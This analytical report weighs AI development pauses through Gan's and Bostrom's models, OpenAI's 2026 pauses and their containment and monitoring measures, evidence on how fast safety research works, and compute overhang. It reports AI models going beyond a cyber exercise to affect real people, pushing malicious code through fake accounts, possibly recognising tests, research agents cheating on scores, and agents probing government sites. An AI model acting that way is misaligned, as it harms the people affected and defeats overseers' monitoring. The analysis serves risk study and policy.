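Starting moderately early or late adds little risk in this case. Starting nine months too early adds about three points, and starting four months too late adds about five. Starting much later is more serious, and in the main scenario, where research stays equally productive, a pause of this kind does harm if it starts after month 16.7. People living through the takeoff would not know which month they were in, which is a reason to err on the early side.

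A legal limit on monthly risk can make the best start date earlier or later. Gan applies such limits to the case in the last row of the table. With a limit of 0.30 a month on all the companies' combined hazard, the best start is still month 9.2. With a limit of 0.15, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 comply. In an earlier pause, the company learns too little that still applies to the final models, and by the time a later pause starts, it has already broken the limit. With the limit in Gan's main scenario, 0.049 a month, no 12-month pause of this kind complies.

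### What the disagreement turns on

Part of the disagreement is about what "early" means. Gan's "early" pause begins when AI can do all software engineering, which is well beyond most of the period Bostrom wants to hurry through. Someone could accept both arguments and favor moving quickly to that point, then pausing.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how dangerous it is to keep a very capable model without developing it further. Bostrom treats the launch as the main danger, so he considers a finished but undeployed system fairly safe to study. In Gan's scenario, a model near the end of the takeoff carries a hazard of 0.18 a month or more even if the company makes no further progress. If strict containment could cut that hazard by nine-tenths, the value of a one-month pause in month 17 would be about 0.04 instead of −0.13. A late delay therefore makes sense only if the company can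 contain a dangerous model securely while studying it.

The two models also differ in their assumptions about learning. In Gan's main scenario, a pause yields as much learning in its twelfth month as in its first. In Bostrom's, the best opportunities run out within a year or so, so a short pause at the most productive moment is better than a long one. Neither assumption is based on data. On present knowledge, the stronger case is for pausing for some time before models become hard to contain and keeping the ability to pause again later, because pausing somewhat too early does little harm in Gan's scenario and the large gains Bostrom expects from a well-timed pause may not occur.

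### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its research twice in the second half of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company made the first pause because of a security incident involving its models and the AI company Hugging Face, and because of preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's safety framework.

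The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while researchers trained smaller models and looked for evidence that those models behaved as intended. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

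The company used the time mainly for containment and monitoring. It isolated risky workloads from the internet and from each other, and had its own models attack the barriers to test them. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. If staff can't determine within 30 minutes whether an urgent alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it covers, and will keep doing so after the company's pause ends.

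The later pause covered training and evaluation of the most capable models and ran from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. It followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. However, Condon (2026) reported at the time, in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, that OpenAI decided to pause on September 25 or 26, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

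Training now runs without an internet connection, according to the summary of the November document in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also halt the output of models in research jobs within 35 seconds of giving the order.

Most of this work lowers w, the term in Gan's formula for the danger of operating the models that already exist. That is valuable in itself, and it also makes it safer for the company to wait with a capable model during any later pause. OpenAI also moved its safety and alignment workloads to the new, more secure systems first, so this research could restart soonest. Holding back the largest run until smaller ones had produced evidence resembles Bostrom's advice to choose the date based on test results.

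We can't tell from the pauses how much a month of delay is worth. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the risk before and after either one, and nobody knows what would have happened without them. Capabilities also kept advancing, since some research continued in August and paused work resumed job by job. OpenAI had to pause again a month after the first set of new controls, which suggests that those controls had not closed every gap, but it could also mean that better monitoring was finding problems that it would previously have missed.

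Both pauses were also very short. In Gan's scenario, a two-week pause at the start would lower the total risk from 75 to about 73.6 percent, a change far too small to detect from the outside. OpenAI chose to start and end both pauses itself, so they are weak evidence about whether a government could enforce a year-long one. Future pauses would be more informative if the company ran the same tests of its models' behaviour before and after each one and published both sets of results.

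## Estimating how fast safety research lowers the risk

In Gan's scenario, a year's pause achieves a lot because each month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan chose that figure to match a judgement, and nobody has measured the actual rate. If it is nearer 1 or 2 percent, the same pause achieves much less.

### What a measurement would need

To measure the effect of safety research directly, testers would compare how often two equally capable models cause a catastrophe, one built with today's safety methods and the other with those of a year ago. They can't count catastrophes, so they have to count something less serious and assume that its frequency falls at the same rate as the risk of catastrophe.

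A recent incident gives a rough idea of how many trials this takes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That is 21 percent, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. If research lowered this rate as fast as Gan's scenario assumes, testers would need about 8,000 runs of each model to detect one month's progress reliably, but only about 100 to detect a year's. Yearly measurement therefore looks feasible for behaviour this common, but rarer and more dangerous behaviour would take far more runs.

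Testers would also have to confirm that the two models were equally capable, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A lower rate of bad behaviour can be misleading too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested, and only better training would lower the hazard outside the test.

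Counts of papers and spending measure effort, but the return on effort varies. In Gan's scenario, giving safety research 20 times as much compute makes it only 2.74 times as fast, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns to compute.

Benchmark scores come closer, but they cover only the failures someone has thought to test. If a tenth of the hazard comes from failures with no benchmark, perfect scores on every existing benchmark would cut the hazard at most tenfold. The risk ceiling in Gan's scenario requires a much larger cut.

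### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline together

Gan asks what a regulator can promise before anyone knows how productive safety research is. One promise is a ceiling on the monthly hazard, set at about 0.049 for three companies combined. The other is a deadline: no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety productivity is at least 0.57 of the fitted value. The reasoning goes as follows:

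1. Without any safety knowledge, simply operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
2. At the fitted productivity, and with all of the company's compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months.
3. The halvings therefore take at least 17.2 months in total.
4. The takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows another 12, so there are 30 months available.
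5. Research can be slower than the fitted value and still finish in time, but not slower than 17.2/30, or 0.57 of it.

Below 0.57, no rule can meet both promises, however the regulator arranges the pauses. Reaching 0.57 doesn't guarantee success either, because the calculation assumes that every chip is used for safety research for the whole 30 months, which leaves none to build the final model.

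Of Gan's two plans, the one that is worse for customers works at 0.69. It starts with a year of safety research, then follows the original development path with all spare compute going to safety. Compute quadruples during that year, so capability research then needs only an eighth of it instead of half.

This policy has to cut the hazard about 114-fold, twice as much as the first step requires, because advancing at full pace adds as much hazard as operating the model. At 0.69 of the fitted productivity, the hazard falls about sevenfold in the first year and another sixteenfold in the next 18 months. The total risk of catastrophe is then 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither find a policy that works nor show that none exists.

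A version that returns most of the compute to customers after the first year needs 1.08 times the fitted productivity, so it would fail even if Gan's guess were exactly right.

If safety research is less productive than the fitted estimate, either development takes longer or the risk rises. A hazard ceiling that slows development when needed would cause 25 months of delay if research were half as productive as the estimate, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. A fixed limit on research compute would keep the dates predictable, but the risk would depend on how well the research went. A regulator who fears a rival more than an accident might prefer the limit on compute.

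These thresholds also depend on how dangerous AI is. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent instead of 75 and the ceiling stayed the same, safety research would need only about 0.35 times the fitted productivity, because the final model's risk would start much closer to the ceiling.

### Reasons to expect fast progress

Amodei thinks that alignment research has become far more productive since 2023. He compares studying that year's models to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria", and believes that an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. If "greatly" means at least halving the later hazard in two years, research has to remove about 2.8 percent of what remains each month, a third of the rate in Gan's scenario. Amodei does not estimate the current rate.

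Models have become harder to misuse. AISI's testers needed only minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours for a model from a later generation, roughly 40 times as long. They still succeeded with every system they tested, and a model that resists misuse may still pursue goals of its own.

Some recent evidence comes from AI systems that do alignment research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five AI agents ten known problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and used the score to choose its next attempt. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

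The agents reduced all ten failures, and the improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on their own methods. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

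The comparison is tilted in the agents' favor, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. Even so, a laboratory could run hundreds of such experiments for the price of a few days of a researcher's time. *ReSI (2026)* describes another automated loop, which keeps a change to a model only if it passes a fixed check.

All of this research depends on having a score to improve. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct AI agents that create new benchmarks, and found that people are still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues found that human ideas gave their agents no advantage, but those agents had their benchmarks from the start. Automation seems to have sped up the search for fixes much more than the search for unknown problems.

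### Reasons to expect slow progress

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's summary of these results, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), explains that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that other methods can't yet fully replace reading it. Safety researchers may still have made progress in 2026, but some of what they had already achieved is losing its value, so part of each month's work only makes up for the loss.

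Two reviews by METR show that we can learn little from a low risk about how productive safety research is. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the danger from its models was low, partly because their capabilities were limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk from newer models was also low, mainly because of limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", though their review was fairly quick and based only on that report.

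The level of risk alone doesn't show whether safety research works. A model may be safe only because it is weak, and risk can rise even when research is reducing it. If new capabilities multiply the risk by ten while research halves it twice, the risk still ends up 2.5 times higher. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's rating of this danger from very low to low, though Anthropic thought the evidence could still support the lower rating. To estimate the effect of safety research from such a change, an assessor would need to know how much capability alone had added to the risk, and ratings in words are too coarse for that. Outsiders can't always publish the details either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

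A deeper objection is that researchers may not know when they have made progress. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can safely test whether a powerful AI would do great harm by giving it the chance. Researchers have to use substitutes such as honesty tests and judge how much they can infer from the results about the real danger. People are bad at some of these judgements. Training AI agents to win human approval makes the problem worse, because the mistakes left in their work will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

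Bowkis and colleagues also worry about evidence that looks independent but isn't. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is secretly working against its developers, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose they all rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that there is still a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong and the studies are worthless. The chance that the model is working against its developers is then about 5 percent, about 50 times higher. A company that believed the lower number might release the model, and the research would then have raised the risk.

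This objection applies less to the automated work by Chen and colleagues, who chose problems that fixed tests could score. They agree that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. They also found cheating in 2.4 percent of their agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to hide the cheating.

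### Forecasts of how long alignment will take

Expert forecasts are another possible source. In the 2022 survey used for the simulated race between catastrophe and alignment, the median respondent expected a solution in 2060, 38 years later. If that means a 50 percent chance of a solution by then, it corresponds to a constant exit rate of about 1.8 percent a year.

To convert the date into safety productivity, we have to define "solution". If it means cutting the hazard a thousandfold in 38 years, the hazard must fall by about 1.5 percent a month, less than a fifth of the rate in Gan's scenario. But the respondents answered before AI agents could do useful alignment research, so their forecast is better treated as a cautious case than a best estimate.

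Other expert evidence addresses different questions. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites are about how likely a disaster is. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts in companies, government, charities and universities, but it covers how oversight of AI is likely to change.

The table shows what different rates would mean for a 12-month pause at the start of Gan's scenario, if the full-speed risk is 75 percent and safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of compute.

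| Later hazard removed per month | Where the rate comes from | Time to halve the hazard | Total risk with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Research achieves nothing | Never | 76% |
| 1.5% | 2022 survey, if a solution means a thousandfold cut | 46 months | 69% |
| 2.8% | A halving in two years, as one reading of Amodei | 24 months | 63% |
| 4.8% | Least that could keep Gan's ceiling and deadline | 14 months | 55% |
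| 5.8% | Least that Gan's workable policy needs | 12 months | 50% |
| 8.3% | Gan's fitted value | 8 months | 40% |

Present evidence doesn't rule out any of these rates. An early pause lowers the risk in every row except the top one, but at the lower rates there is no basis for promising that one year will be enough. A government that can't exclude the rates in the second and third rows should plan for a longer pause or make its length depend on results.

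### Whether the knowledge carries over to stronger models

A month of research is worth much more if its results still work on later models, as Gan's main scenario assumes. Each fixed amount of knowledge halves the hazard, so if half of the knowledge becomes obsolete by the end of the takeoff, the hazard is halved only half as many times. A 114-fold reduction then shrinks to its square root, about 11-fold. In that case, the policy of learning first and developing later needs research to be more productive than the fitted value.

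There is direct evidence that alignment work transfers to somewhat larger or more capable models. The best methods in the study by Chen and colleagues kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had trained on. In an early experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 also trained an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65 percent on a behavioural test, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is encouraging for a plan in which each model helps to align the next. But Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how companies now achieve much of the gain in capability.

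Safety methods also need to work on models more capable than those they were tested on. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can reliably test their methods only on models weaker than people, whose bad behaviour is often obvious, and that these methods may stop working on stronger models. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. For example, reading a model's reasoning helps only while the model writes it down.

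Some safety research will probably stay useful longer than the rest. Secure computer systems and the habit of testing before release should remain useful with any model, though a stronger model will put them under more strain. A training method that fixes flattery in today's models may need replacing within one model generation. If researchers learned little from the models of 2023 about those of 2026, as Amodei's comparison suggests, they may also learn little from today's models about the first superhuman ones. He would presumably reply that today's models already deceive and cheat in ways that matter, whereas the earlier ones didn't. Nobody knows, however, whether much stronger models will fail in similar ways.

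### Whether a pause would keep research productive

A pause could make some safety research more productive. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that rapid progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and a pause would let these catch up. It would also help with slow experiments. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each test was quick. They expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, so researchers would need many long runs to see them, and they worry that this will make alignment improve more slowly than capability. A pause would give researchers time for these runs while capability stands still.

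A pause's effect on safety research depends heavily on its rules. The strictest pause would shut down automated researchers along with everything else inside the company. Allowing a small amount of compute would keep much of their work going, since each experiment used one chip for half an hour, but research on the largest models would need more.

The main threat to productivity is that researchers may run out of things to learn from the same models. Some failures don't appear until a more capable model exists, and automated researchers can't improve a score that nobody has defined. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on several past generations of models to predict which failures the next generation will show. Researchers could do much of that work during a pause, using models that already exist.

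Researchers might therefore learn more from several shorter pauses, each following an advance, than from one long pause of the same total length. After each advance, they could apply their existing methods to the new model and get the first real measurements of how much protection carries over. But the later pauses would involve more dangerous models.

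## Checking whether unused compute and new algorithms cancel the delay

A pause stops companies from training stronger models, but unless its rules go further, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, companies can use these accumulated chips and methods, called the overhang, to train much stronger models right away. If the overhang is large enough, AI may soon be almost as capable as it would have been without the pause.

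Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause could therefore do more harm than good. The strongest form of the objection concerns safety as well as speed. During the pause, safety researchers can study only old models. Afterwards, new models arrive so quickly that researchers have less time with each, just when that time is most valuable. Evaluators fall behind, and governments have to respond to several years of change in a few months. On this view, society would have been better off with the same progress spread evenly over the whole period. Leicht, who finds pacing more promising, thinks it would be a "blunder" to halt progress and resume later from a worse position.

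Compute overhang comes from chips. In Gan's scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months, so it has four times as much after a one-year pause. Algorithmic overhang comes from better methods, which get the same result from less compute. If methods become six times as efficient in a year, a training run after the pause achieves as much as a run six times its size would have before. With both kinds of overhang, the first large run after the pause would be equivalent to using the old methods with 24 times the compute of the last run before it.

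Whether unused compute, new algorithms or both build up during a pause depends on its rules. If companies may not train larger models but may do everything else, both build up. A freeze on new chips prevents compute overhang but lets methods improve. If companies must stop research as well as training larger models, mostly chips accumulate, plus whatever outsiders publish.

### Catching up or resuming at the old rate

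In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman sets out what the disagreement depends on and describes two simple pictures of progress. In one, a company that has paused quickly catches up to an underlying curve. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a company that pauses for a year stays a year behind. He expects the truth to be somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

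To tell them apart, he suggests imagining that someone had trained a model as large as GPT-4 in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, then chips were the main thing missing, and a company with enough chips can catch up. If it would have been much worse, then the experience and methods gained between 2018 and GPT-4 mattered, and chips alone can't replace them.

A full recovery after a pause is doubtful. Companies learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one. A pause also interrupts feedback loops in which better models speed up research, bring in revenue, attract investors and staff, and generate useful data. These loops have grown much stronger since 2023 because AI now does a large share of the research. A company that has paused for a year lacks the models that would have helped it during that year.

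Overhang also matters only if the restriction ends suddenly or companies find a way round it. But Stein-Perlman says a restriction could end suddenly if it has an expiry date, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it in alarm at a rival's progress.

### What catching up does to the total risk

Gan calculates what happens if a company gains nothing from a 12-month pause except more compute. Gan assumes that the pause comes at the start of the takeoff, that safety research achieves nothing, and that the company afterwards gives half its compute to capability research again.

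Research speed in the scenario rises with the square root of compute. Since compute quadruples during the pause, the company restarts at twice its original speed. Let t be the month in which it would have reached some level of capability without the pause, and t′ the month in which it reaches that level with the pause. Gan's equations then give

2^(t′/12) = 2^(t/12) + 1

Without the pause, the takeoff ends in month 18. Putting 18 into the formula gives an end in month 23.2 with the pause, a delay of only about five months. Growth in compute cancels nearly seven of the twelve months. The company's advantage shrinks as it moves up the levels, but it still goes through the last and most dangerous ones about 1.35 times as fast as it would have without the pause.

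In this example, catching up makes the company safer. The first model carries a state hazard of only 0.00235 a month, so a year of waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. Crossing the later levels faster saves 0.201 of state hazard, and the step hazard stays the same. In total the cumulative hazard falls by 0.173, from 1.386 to 1.213, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent. (A pause without any learning raised the risk slightly in the earlier calculation, but there the company went back to its original pace.)

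A pause lowers the total risk only if it begins before month 12.8. The hazard it prevents afterwards hardly depends on when it starts, but the hazard during the pause rises steeply as models improve. A pause that begins in month 15, when the company is halfway up the capability range, would add about 0.64 to the hazard while it lasts and prevent about 0.25 afterwards, bringing the total risk to about 83 percent.

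All of this assumes that step hazard grows only in proportion to speed. The overhang objection holds that rushed advances are more dangerous, which means ζ is above 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula. In Gan's scenario, their formula implies that the early pause stops being useful once ζ reaches about 1.6. At ζ = 2, where doubling the speed doubles the step hazard of each advance, faster progress after the pause adds 0.287 of step hazard but saves only 0.201 of state hazard, so total risk rises to about 78 percent.

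However, a pause is of little use if people learn nothing from it, and the results change when safety research works. The table shows the total risk of catastrophe with a 12-month pause at the start, calculated with Gan's equations. The lower two rows assume that research is as productive as in the main scenario. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent.

| Safety research | Company returns to its original pace | Company uses all its extra compute | Same, with ζ = 2 |
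|---|---|---|---|
| Achieves nothing | 76% | 70% | 78% |
| Keeps its usual 5 percent of compute | 40% | 52% | 59% |
| Also gets the compute freed by the pause | 15% | 20% | 24% |

Overhang lowers the risk in the top row but raises it in the other two, where the company would have learned something useful in the seven months that overhang cancels. In the middle row, catching up removes about a third of the pause's benefit, or more than half if rushed advances are also more dangerous.

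But it never cancels the whole benefit in those rows. Even with ζ at 2, the pause lowers total risk as long as safety research at its usual share removes more than about 1.3 percent of the later hazard each month. This threshold is slightly below the 1.5 percent inferred from the 2022 survey. Overhang alone would therefore make an early pause harmful only if safety research were very unproductive or ζ were well above 2.

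Gan's model also leaves out the danger of running more copies of existing models during a pause. A reader of Stein-Perlman's essay points out that running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, guessing about 10,000 to train GPT-4 and about eight to run it. If chips accumulate while training stops, people can therefore run more and more copies. If state hazard rose in proportion to a company's compute, the year of waiting would add 0.061 instead of 0.028, and the later levels would become more dangerous instead of less, because more copies of each model would be running. Without any safety learning, the total risk would then be about 82 percent. Proportional growth is probably too pessimistic, since a thousand copies answering customers' questions don't create a thousand separate chances to lose control. Still, an assessor should ask how the accumulating chips are used during a pause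 as well as after it.

### A search for precedents

Jeffrey Heninger looked at other technologies that stopped and restarted to see whether progress ever caught up afterward. In its summary, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* concludes that it did not.

Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. The graphs came from a database of 135 cost and production records and from 21 case studies of how a technology's best performance changed over time. If a graph had that shape, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that a government had banned and later allowed again.

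The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other purposes. Engines improved enormously over the next two decades because air forces wanted jets, but private buyers could not get jet engines until about 1958. Progress did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. The record then rose quickly for two years, but it never quite got back to the old trend, and another pause followed.

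Optical cables are a closer match because their capacity stalled and then jumped back to its trend. But no outside event caused the stall. One generation of the technology needed three separate inventions to work together, and engineers were stuck until they did. Particle accelerators alternated between slow and fast periods for similar reasons.

U.S. Prohibition (1920–1933) looked like a promising test case because industry in general became much more efficient during those years. Heninger found no usable figures for the cost of making alcohol, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that the price fell suddenly.

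Heninger offers some explanations for the lack of precedents. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974 American biologists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA. They resumed the following year under strict guidelines, parts of which remain. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, and the talent returns slowly. And if a technology accounts for much of the demand for its inputs, banning it also slows the production and improvement of those inputs. AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips, so a pause should leave companies with fewer and worse chips than they would otherwise have had. Heninger concludes that after a pause AI would be more likely to progress at a similar or slower rate than to return quickly to the trend.

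This is useful evidence that overhang isn't inevitable, but not strong evidence that AI would avoid it. Very few of the technologies in the collections had stopped because of a war or a law. Heninger doesn't count them, so it's unclear whether overhang followed in one case out of five or one out of fifty.

Defenders of the objection can also reply that AI is unusual because compute is its bottleneck. A better engine won't speed up a technology that needs a new idea to advance, but a company with four times the chips can immediately start a larger training run. The land speed record was the only case in which progress depended so heavily on a single input, and the only one with rapid growth after an outside interruption.

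That record also resembles AI in that engines kept improving because somebody else was paying for them. During a pause on training, AI companies and other buyers would still need chips, the companies to serve their customers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. Heninger's point about falling demand therefore applies mainly to a long ban that discourages investment in the whole industry. It gives little reassurance about a one-year pause in which companies use all their chips to serve customers.

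### What drives progress in AI

How much a pause can achieve depends on what it stops, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that training larger models is no longer the main source of progress. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms have contributed the most to recent gains in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated. A legal limit of 10^26 operations per training run would therefore have allowed most of these models.

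An outside estimate supports this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) found that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the method places many models on one capability scale, adds data on each model's training compute, and estimates statistically how much of the improvement the extra compute explains. It attributes the rest to better software. If training compute quadruples in a year and algorithms become six times as efficient, algorithms supply about 56 percent of the combined growth (measured on a logarithmic scale). Freezing the size of training runs would then cut the pace of that growth by less than half.

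Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that such estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change the results almost tenfold. Much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Companies could keep collecting and cleaning data during a pause on training, so these improvements could accumulate as easily as new algorithms.

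Another complication is that some methods are useful only in large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, and it seemed to help little. It became very useful once models had grown. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient.

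This affects a limit on training runs in two opposite ways. Researchers find fewer good ideas while the limit lasts because they can't tell which ones would work at a larger scale. But the ideas they have may turn out to help more than anyone expected once the limit ends, so capability could jump further than small experiments had suggested. Davidson thinks such surprises are small in normal times because companies measure the value of their algorithms every few months, at close to their current scale. Under a long limit, companies couldn't measure that value at any larger scale.

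### AI's own contribution

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Over 11 weeks, METR examined performance data, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

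The doubling is uncertain. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR nevertheless saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration.

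Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the doubling would require:

1. Capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate and overall progress doubles, algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Allowing for doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
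2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has changed, the increase in labour must be the square of the increase in progress, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After some months of rapid progress, the labour needed is perhaps 10 times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. The agreement is striking, but people judge their own productivity poorly.

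The first of these steps also affects how much a pause could achieve. If algorithms improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast doubled overall progress, they must have supplied between half and two-thirds of it before the acceleration, and would now supply between 75 and 83 percent. If that is right, freezing the amount of compute in each training run would slow Anthropic's progress by only a quarter or less. Most of the progress would continue inside the company, as cheaper and more capable models of the permitted size.

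A limit on training runs might also miss reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, depending on how the law defines a run. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

### Tadepalli's reply about research compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that progress has accelerated but disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR ruled out growth in training compute, but researchers also use compute to test ideas, and a company whose staff suddenly have ten times as many ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips.

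Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI multiplies researchers' work by 2.5 and the company increases research compute by the same factor, progress also rises 2.5 times, since the exponents add up to 1. Labour accounts for 55 percent of this acceleration and compute for 45 percent. Applying this split to the 80 percent that METR attributed to AI leaves AI with about 44 percent, which is how Tadepalli arrives at less than half. Labour alone would have had to increase more than fivefold to produce the same acceleration.

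The argument assumes that Anthropic did what a sensible company would do, and outsiders can't check this because the company redacted most of the relevant evidence. Chips are scarce, and every chip used for experiments is one fewer for training or customers. If Anthropic could increase its research compute only a little, AI again gets most of the credit. The staff's reports of a twelvefold gain also fit Cotra's larger estimate of the change in labour better than the 2.5 in this example. But those reports would also fit Tadepalli's view if much of the extra work had little value.

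The two accounts have fairly similar implications for the design of a pause. AI may well have caused the acceleration by making extra experiments worthwhile, but the acceleration may still depend on the chips that run them. In the example above, holding research compute at its old level would have cut the speed-up from 2.5 times to about 1.7 times. Tadepalli therefore thinks the result favours rules that restrict research compute.

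A freeze on chips would have effects that a limit on training runs doesn't. Training runs would soon stop growing, and experiments would have to compete for a fixed supply of chips. AI systems that do research also need chips, so their number could grow only as models took less compute to run. But progress wouldn't stop. If better tools doubled the amount of research labour while research compute stayed the same, software would still improve about 46 percent faster, according to the formula. A company could also divert chips that serve its customers, or rent chips from the large part of the market that isn't working on frontier AI. Kaplan considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a freeze would probably still slow algorithmic progress considerably.

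### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy for compute overhang is to slow the growth of chips during the pause. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause delays the end of the takeoff by 5.2 months if compute quadruples while the company waits. The delay is 8.4 months if compute doubles, and the full 12 months if it doesn't grow at all. Algorithmic overhang would remain unless the pause also restricted research.

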